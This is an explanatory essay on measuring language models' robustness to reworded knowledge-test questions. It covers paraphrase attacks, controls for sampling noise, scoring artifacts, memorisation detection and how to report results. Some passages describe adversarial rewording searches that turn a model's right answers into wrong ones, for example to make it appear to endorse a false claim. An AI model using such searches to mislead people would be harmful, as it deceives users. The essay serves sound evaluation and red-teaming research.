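Llama 2 70B had a win rate of 32.23% on the original requests and 29.18% on average over all eleven wordings. Taking the worst wording of each request gave 9.38%, and taking the best gave 54.86%. The paraphrases made little difference on average, but choosing the best result for each request instead of the worst raised the win rate by about 45 points. The worst case isn't a true lower bound, since a twelfth wording could do worse.

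The worst wording was rarely the same across models. The three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording on about 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. Random picks from eleven wordings would match about 0.8% and 9% of the time, so the overlap was only slightly above chance.

Cao and colleagues also compared the full rankings of the wordings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank them identically. W was 0.24 across all seven models, while random rankings would average 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14. Across the three Llama models it was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for random rankings.

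The researchers conclude that each model has its own weak spots. That may be right, but the low agreement between models on which wording is worst could also arise by chance, if the worst wording was often just the one where the model happened to answer badly or the GPT-4 evaluator happened to judge badly. Testing each wording several times on each model would help separate the two explanations.

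### Would the model have failed anyway?

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the unaltered planet question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. An attack's success rate includes these random errors. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at its default settings, which leave this randomness on.

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of answering each question wrongly on any attempt, and nothing anyone does to the wording matters. Over nine independent attempts, the share of questions with at least one error is:

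1 − 0.97⁹ = 24%

An attack with nine useless rewrites per question would therefore report a success rate of 24%.

The control for this is to ask the unaltered question as many times as the attack asks rewritten ones, and to count failures in the same way:

effect of rewriting = share of questions failed in at least one of nine rewrites − share failed in at least one of nine repeats

If an attack succeeded on 48% of the questions and the repeats failed on 24%, rewriting would account for only the other 24 points.

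A tester has to run the repeats, because the average error rate isn't enough to predict the result. Suppose instead that the model gets 6% of the questions wrong half the time and never misses the others. Its error rate is again 3% per attempt, but after nine attempts it has missed only about 6% of the questions at least once, rather than 24%. Errors on real tests are likely to be spread unevenly across questions, as the clustering in PromptAttack's results suggests, so 24% is the high end for this error rate.

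Hou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to check that MASTER's successes come from rewriting and not from repeated sampling. In their main experiments, they also set the tested models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, identical prompts can produce slightly different outputs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes this to rounding in the hardware and to providers processing several users' requests together. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition in Brittlebench only once, so they treat their measure of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

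A temperature of zero can also make the repeated-question control misleading. If a model puts 41% of its probability on Mercury and 40% on Venus, it will answer Mercury nearly every time at zero temperature, so the repeats show no errors. Yet almost any edit, even an extra space, could change the answer to Venus. The edit would have caused that change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model has a particular problem with extra spaces.

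### Comparing one edit with another

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that change one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and treat any change in the answers as an effect of that fact. It adds harmless edits as a baseline. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. The model was sensitive to edits, but the experiment gave no good evidence that it was especially sensitive to gender.

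This comparison is fair only if the edits match in size. Yang and colleagues measure the share of tokens that the gender swap changes, then ask a language model for a paraphrase that changes about the same share. They allow up to 50 attempts, and if none comes close enough, they use the nearest one that changes fewer tokens than the swap. As simpler baselines, they also try adding a fixed irrelevant sentence and repeating the unchanged prompt.

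Applying this method to an earlier study of medical advice left only 5 of 120 tests with a significant effect of gender or writing style. But the method can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

A knowledge test could use the same design. A tester who finds that the persona "You are an astronomer" lowers a score could compare it with a sentence of the same length that assigns no role. If both lower the score equally, the persona isn't the cause.

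Yang and colleagues also found that counting changed answers is a weak way to detect differences. If a model's probability for the right answer falls from 95% to 85%, its answer stays the same, so the drop isn't counted. Comparing the probabilities detected effects much more reliably, but this requires access to them.

According to *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), different changes to a prompt are largely interchangeable and may just be different ways of adding noise. Small changes such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect on performance. That view fits the result on gender swaps, but it can't be true of every change. In Brittlebench, padding prompts with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about six times as many points as padding them with spaces.

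### When the scoring misses a right answer

If a scoring program recognizes only one answer format, measured accuracy can fall when a rewritten instruction changes only how the model phrases its answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way.

One study gave seven models the same questions in twelve templates, which differ in how they word the instruction, label the options and request an answer. It scored the four open models on multiple-choice tests in two ways. In probability scoring, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. In judge scoring, the model writes an answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash decides whether it matches the correct one.

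Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when answers were scored by probability. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Random guessing among four options gives a score of 25%, so the program was probably comparing probabilities that had little to do with the answer the model would have written.

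The table shows how consistent the ranking of the four open models was across templates, where 1 means the ranking never changed. For the last column, human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each test under all twelve templates.

| Test | Rank correlation, probability scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
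| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On GPQA Diamond, the judge made the ranking only moderately stable. Including the three commercial models raises the correlation to 0.90, perhaps because the gaps between all seven models are larger.

Hua and colleagues regard the figures in the last column as evidence that templates hardly matter. That is a generous reading of the GPQA result, since Gemma 2 answered 48% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Gemma 2 is a small model and the questions are very hard, so many of these changes may come from guessing. Still, its average accuracy could stay almost the same while its worst-case accuracy fell sharply.

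The study's templates don't change the test question itself, so its results don't show how typos or paraphrases in the question affect accuracy. The results are a good reason to distrust old results that combine new templates with probability scoring, but they don't explain the losses from misspelled questions in Brittlebench.

As an alternative to a judge model, Hua and colleagues scored a set of competition maths problems with a program that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. The program's rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for each.

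Judges can be sensitive to wording too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges each compared pairs of responses to ten questions, using two differently worded instructions with the same meaning. The preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases. However, choosing the better of two responses is more subjective than checking an answer against a key. Hua and colleagues also got nearly identical accuracies on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

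### A shift towards one answer

Damaged text can make a model favour one answer for every question. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on deciding whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When they removed all the nouns from both texts or shuffled the words, they found strong shifts towards one answer. These changes don't preserve the content, and people can't solve many of the altered items, so the experiment doesn't test rewording. But it shows how a shift in answers can distort a score.

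DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the original items in MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. After the nouns were removed, it gave a single answer to 87% of them. A model that almost always answers "neither" gets few items right when the correct answer is something else, even if it still gives "contradicts" a higher probability on items where that is correct than on other items.

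To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate what they call centred accuracy. They take the average score that the model gives each answer over all the altered items, subtract it from the score on each item, and then pick the highest result. Here is a made-up example for one multiple-choice question:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all questions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
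| Score on this question | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference | −0.05 | **+0.15** | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The model would answer A, but its probability for A is slightly lower than usual and its probability for B is much higher. Centred accuracy therefore counts its answer as B. The method works without an answer key but requires the model's scores, which some commercial services don't provide. It also works best when the right answers are spread evenly over the options.

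The correction makes a large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure how much of a model's performance above chance survives a change:

share kept = (accuracy after the change − chance) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance)

With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% by ordinary accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. The correction reduced GPT-4o's measured loss from 28.2 points to 20.9, so about a quarter of that loss came from the shift towards one answer.

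Nobody has shown that typos or paraphrases cause shifts this large on a knowledge test, but a tester can easily check for them by counting how often the model picks each answer letter before and after the rewrite.

### Has the model memorised the published wording?

MMLU's questions have been on the internet for years, so a model may have seen them in training. If it learned to connect the exact wording with the right letter, a faithful paraphrase could break that connection. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* to look for overfitting, which here means reliance on a particular test's wording. Their method is called C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector).

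In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku rephrased every MMLU question and left the options unchanged. The researchers then counted two kinds of question for each model:

- b = questions that the model got right in the original wording only
- c = questions that it got right in the new wording only

C-BOD applies McNemar's test, which calculates (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). A large value means the difference between b and c is unlikely to be due to chance. If b is significantly larger than c, C-BOD labels the model as overfitted.

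Of 27 open models, 22 got this label. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.15% in relative terms, or 2.75% counting only the models with a significant loss. The paper's abstract gives the 2.75% figure. All five OpenAI models tested also lost accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 83.88% to 81.46% and GPT-5 mini from 90.56% to 88.35%.

These losses are statistically significant, but McNemar's test shows only that the new wording is harder for the model, so it can't justify the label on its own. General sensitivity to edits would produce the same result, as would a small number of questions damaged by the rewrite. GPT-5 mini's loss of 2.2 points is about one question in 45.

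The researchers checked the rewrites carefully. A reasoning model compared every pair and found errors in 1% to 2% of them, which the researchers corrected, and people reviewed about a fifth of the MMLU rewrites. Even so, two of the six examples in the paper seem to have changed the question:

- An algebra problem has 7 divided by "the reciprocal of the larger integer" equal to 4. The rewrite drops "the reciprocal of", which gives a different equation. As printed, neither version has a whole-number solution.
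- A biology question asks which option is not "a characteristic" of bacteria. The rewrite asks which fails to represent "a defining trait", and a genuine characteristic might not be a defining one.

The paper attributes the model's errors on both to its reliance on familiar phrases.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate open models tended to lose more accuracy, which they interpret as a sign of deeper overfitting. But spoiled questions would produce a similar trend. Suppose the rewriting reduces every model to guessing on 4% of the questions. A model that started at 90% would lose 2.9% of its original score, while one that started at 40% would lose 1.5%, because a smaller share of its score is above the guessing level. Among the OpenAI models, by contrast, the most accurate one lost the least.

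The results on GPQA are hard to reconcile with memorised wording. Cohen-Inger and colleagues say that models have had little exposure to this newer test, so rephrasing should do less harm there. Several models lost much more:

| Model | Relative loss on MMLU | Relative loss on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1.86% | 14.93% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.61% | 10.62% |
| Llama 3B | 1.13% | 9.05% |
| Qwen 4B | 4.04% | 3.92% |

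This comparison is rough because a different model rephrased the GPQA questions and there were only 546 of them. Scoring errors may also have affected the results. A version of Phi-4 trained to reason scored 16.85% on the original GPQA questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer letter in the model's output.

A model that stays accurate when questions are rephrased may still have seen them in training. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded MMLU questions reached GPT-4's level on the test. If a model can learn an answer from one wording and use it for another, it could have seen the whole test and still show no loss under C-BOD.

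Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested more directly whether exposure matters. The training data of the OLMo models are public, so they searched a version of those data for text from each test item. They then compared the accuracy that four open models lost on items whose premise turned up in the search with the accuracy the models lost on the other items. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference. These differences went in both directions, and the average was close to zero, at −0.8 points.

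Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had two other language models write new items from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, which none of the tested models could have seen. Some items imitated MNLI's style, in which words such as "not" often reveal the right answer, and others avoided such clues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on the others. The researchers conclude that models do well on damaged versions of MNLI because these clues survive, not because the models remember the items.

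This counts against a general link between exposure and robustness, but it doesn't refute C-BOD. Cohen-Inger and colleagues expect a model that has memorised a question to do worse when the wording changes, whereas Talman and Chatzikyriakidis expect it to do better than other models on damaged text, because it can recognise the item from what remains. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's search also mostly found the source texts of the premises, often from Wikipedia, and rarely the test items themselves. Having read a Wikipedia passage is quite different from having memorised an MMLU question with its answer.

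A fairer test of memorised wording would combine the two designs. After a model's training ended, researchers could write new questions in the style of MMLU, match them in difficulty to the published ones, and rephrase both sets in the same way. If accuracy fell by two points on both sets, memorised wording couldn't explain the loss, because the model had never seen the new questions. A two-point drop on the published questions alone would make the case for overfitting much stronger.

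## How should robustness on a knowledge test be reported?

Testers can publish at least four kinds of number about a rewritten knowledge test, and each supports a different claim:

| Number | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over fixed, content-preserving versions | How often the model is right when people word questions in these ways | How the model copes with someone who searches for failures |
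| Worst-case accuracy over the same versions | How many questions the model gets right in every stated wording | The score an ordinary user would see |
| Valid attack success rate | How often a stated attacker, with a stated number of attempts, can turn a right answer into an error without changing the question | How often ordinary rewording causes errors |
| Accuracy on altered items with a new key | Whether the model notices changed facts and knows the new answer | Whether its answers survive rewording |

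Average accuracy across versions of a question predicts accuracy in ordinary use only if the versions resemble what people type. Brittlebench's default typos can alter half the words in a question, which makes it unlike what people type.

*MultiQ&A* (2025) reports both worst-case and best-case robustness and includes the original wording among the versions of each question, so accuracy on the original wording lies between the two. The best case is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that guesses at random on four-option questions, each in five versions, gets about 76% of them right in at least one version.

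### When one number stands in for another

The trade-off between ignoring harmless changes and noticing important ones also appears in fact-checking. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on original claims scored 94.7% on them. When the researchers changed numbers to make true claims false, its accuracy fell to 7–15%, depending on the kind of change. Training on altered claims raised that to 98% or more. But on changes that left true claims true, models trained on every kind of alteration scored 83–91%, while a base model scored 96.7%. A reader who saw only one of these results would choose the wrong model for the other task, and an average would hide the trade-off. *NumPert* (2025), an earlier study of the same task, analyses the two conditions separately.

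*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses one label for failures on rewrites that keep the right answer and failures on rewrites that change it. It tests maths problems that a model solves every time in their original form. A problem counts as "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 percentage points under any one of seven kinds of rewrite, and as "robust" if accuracy never falls by more than 10 points. Six kinds keep the right answer. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is that no solution exists. A problem could be labelled "spurious" even if the model handles every paraphrase and typo and fails only on the contradiction. The label may help predict that something will go wrong, but it doesn't separate trouble with wording from a failure to notice changed facts.

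### A worked report

In this invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. An attack tries up to nine rewrites of each of those 800 questions and makes the model fail on 300. Checkers then read a random 100 of the 300 successful rewrites and find that 40 changed the question.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 300 ÷ 800 | 37.5% |
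| Accuracy after the attack | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Share of successes that are valid | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Valid attack success rate | 37.5% × 0.60 | 22.5%, give or take 3.6 points |
| Accuracy counting only valid failures | (800 − 180) ÷ 1,000 | 62%, give or take 2.9 points |

The margins come from the audit of 100 rewrites. The 60% has a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 9.6 points, and 37.5% of that is 3.6 points. About 12 of the 30 points that the attack seemed to take off the score came from rewrites that changed the question.

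The 22.5% may still understate what this attacker could do. If the attack stops at its first apparent success, then on about 120 questions it stopped at a rewrite that had changed the question's content, and a later rewrite that preserved the content might have worked. A tester can avoid this by checking content during the search, so that the attack continues when a rewrite fails the check.

Checkers also make mistakes, and a tester who has measured their error rates can correct for them:

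corrected valid share = (share accepted − share of altered rewrites accepted) ÷ (share of faithful rewrites accepted − share of altered rewrites accepted)

Cen and colleagues compared AtomEval's automatic gate with human judgments and found that it accepted 94.4% of the faithful rewrites and 18.2% of the altered ones. If a check with those error rates had produced the 60% above, the corrected share would be (0.600 − 0.182) ÷ (0.944 − 0.182) = 55%, and the valid attack success rate would be 20.6%. This correction assumes that the check has the same error rates on successful rewrites as on rewrites in general, which a tester would have to verify.

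The test also needs a control for the model's randomness. Suppose the tester asks each of the 800 original questions nine more times, and the model misses 60 of them at least once. Those 60 are 7.5% of the questions, which leaves about 15 of the 22.5 points attributable to the rewording. This estimate is cautious because all nine repeats keep the question intact, while some of the attack's nine attempts don't.

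Finally, suppose the tester applies one light set of typos to all 1,000 questions and the score falls from 80% to 78%. The tester could then fairly report that the model gets 80% right in the original wording and 78% with light typos, and that an attacker with nine attempts can make roughly 22.5% of its right answers wrong without changing the question's meaning. About a third of those failures would probably have occurred even if the attacker had repeated the question unchanged. Telling ordinary users to expect 50% would be wrong, as would telling someone worried about manipulation to expect a loss of two points.

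### What to publish with the score

Other people can interpret a robustness score only if the tester also publishes these details:

- the part of the prompt that changed (instruction, question, options or layout) and how heavily
- who or what selected the rewrites, whether they did so before or after seeing a model's answers, and which model's answers they used
- the number of attempts per item, preferably with the success rate after one attempt, three attempts and so on
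- the check that the content survived, and its measured error rate
- the rule for reading answers, with the number of unreadable answers before and after the rewrite
- the model version, provider, temperature and reasoning effort
- the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores, calculated from paired answers

The last item matters because the same questions appear in both runs. For n questions, with b right only in the original wording and c right only in the new one, as in C-BOD:

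loss = (b − c) ÷ n

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose that in the typo run of the invented example, 50 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The loss is 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, so it is probably real. A tester who treated the 80% and the 78% as results from two unrelated sets of questions would get a margin of 3.6 points and conclude that the typos might have had no effect.

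That margin describes the loss on similar questions in general, not just on these 1,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) urges testers to say which of the two they mean. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

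An average over three paraphrases is exact for those three, apart from the model's randomness, but they are a small sample of the ways people could ask a question. Fixing this requires more paraphrases rather than more questions.

NIST also describes two tasks on which a group of models had the same average, about 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether logical statements are valid. Results on any single table question were more consistent than results on any single logic question, a difference that the averages don't show.

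### HELM, SCORE and official guidance

HELM, a broad suite of tests for language models, has reported a worst-case score since 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes how it applies mild, natural changes to each item, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings, and measures the model's worst performance across the versions. HELM tests changed facts separately, using only the edits that change the right answer from Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets for two datasets, BoolQ and IMDB film reviews.

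HELM leaves out attacks because searching for the worst rewrite takes too many queries per model. Its "worst case" is therefore the worst result from a short list of mild changes. A high score is evidence that the model handles everyday noise consistently, but not that it would withstand someone trying to make it fail.

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, proposed reporting a range instead of a single figure. They ran nine open models on three tests, including MMLU-Pro, under ten prompts, several option orders and five random seeds. For each model they give the mean accuracy, the lowest and highest accuracy, and a consistency rate:

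consistency rate = pairs of answers that agree ÷ all pairs of answers to the same question, averaged over the questions

If a model answers Mercury under nine prompts and Venus under the tenth, 36 of the 45 pairs of answers agree, so its consistency on that question is 80%. Consistency doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. Qwen2-7B, the smallest model tested, had low accuracy but the highest consistency across random seeds, at 92.5% on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same test varied by only 2.3 points between seeds, but its consistency was 54.4%.

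Only some of SCORE's ten prompts call for step-by-step reasoning, so part of the spread in accuracy may come from how much the model reasons before it answers. Nalbandyan and colleagues also dropped one prompt from their multiple-choice results because it sharply lowered every model's accuracy and they didn't want to exaggerate the spread. That prompt contained contradictory instructions to reply with only a single letter and to conclude with a full sentence. Dropping it is defensible, and they disclose it, but removing a prompt after seeing the scores is still a form of selection. Publishing the range with and without that prompt would let readers judge how much the omission matters.

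Official guidance mentions prompt variation but doesn't yet prescribe a test for it. NIST released a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. As quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft warns that differences in prompt format can cause random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis misses, and lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risk assessments.

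The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further by recommending rephrasing tests and repeated runs (they use five per task), and by having testers report how scores change under each kind of variation. Their evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering exam questions. Across 14 models, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved.

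Guidance from July 2026 comes closer to matching each statistic with the claim it supports. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, advise outside testers to use mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. They also recommend running several trials per item, recording the model's provider and settings, and checking any model used as a judge against human judgments. The document excludes adversarial testing and doesn't specify which rewordings a worst case should cover.

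One of its rules is that testers who adjust a prompt to get the best out of a model should do so on different questions from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they keep the wording that happened to work on the scored questions, and the published score will be too high. An attack's score is too low for the same reason, because the attack keeps the wording that happened to fail.

### Comparing models

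A leaderboard should give every model the same versions of the same questions and read the answers by the same rule. Attacks adapted to each model, such as Dubrovsky and colleagues' selective attacks on MMLU, give different models different versions. A higher attack success rate may then mean that the model is weaker, or only that the attack's search suited it better.

The gap between two models can change with the version of a test, even when both models take the same version. In SCORE, Llama 3.1 405B led Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro by one point under one option order (70.5% to 69.5%) and by twelve under another (75% to 63%). In each order, Nalbandyan and colleagues put all the right answers in one position, an extreme arrangement that helps any model biased towards that letter. A leaderboard that showed only one of these orders would mislead readers. Showing the gap for each version next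 to the average gap avoids this.

The highest score can also be misleading. On AGIEval, a set of human exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B had similar best results, 71.1% and 72.4%, but their lowest results were 60.6% and 68.8%.

A leaderboard can include adversarial rewrites if its operators freeze them first. They could attack every listed model with the same budget, discard the rewrites that change the question, and combine equal numbers from each attack into one test. A model released later would still have an advantage, because nobody had searched for its weaknesses. The operators could reduce this advantage by scoring each model only on rewrites made against other models.

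### Why attack results are worth the cost

Two models can have the same average accuracy but differ greatly in how easily a determined user can get a wrong answer from them. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions, each in 50 wordings, and averages 98%. The first model fails on the same 20 questions in every wording and never fails on the rest. The second fails on every question in exactly one of the 50 wordings. Someone who wants a wrong answer to a particular question, perhaps to make the model appear to endorse a false claim, can't get one from the first model for 980 of the 1,000 questions, but can get one from the second for any question by trying all 50 wordings.

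A fixed list of versions would reveal this difference only if it included the wordings that fail. A search can find failures that nobody thought to list. It also gives developers specific errors to study, provided that someone has checked that the rewording left the questions intact.

The work is manageable for a test of a single model. Attacking a random sample of 400 questions that the model gets right would estimate a success rate of about 22.5% to within four percentage points, not counting the uncertainty from the audit. If the attack finds no failures, the result applies only to the method and number of attempts used, and another attacker might still succeed.
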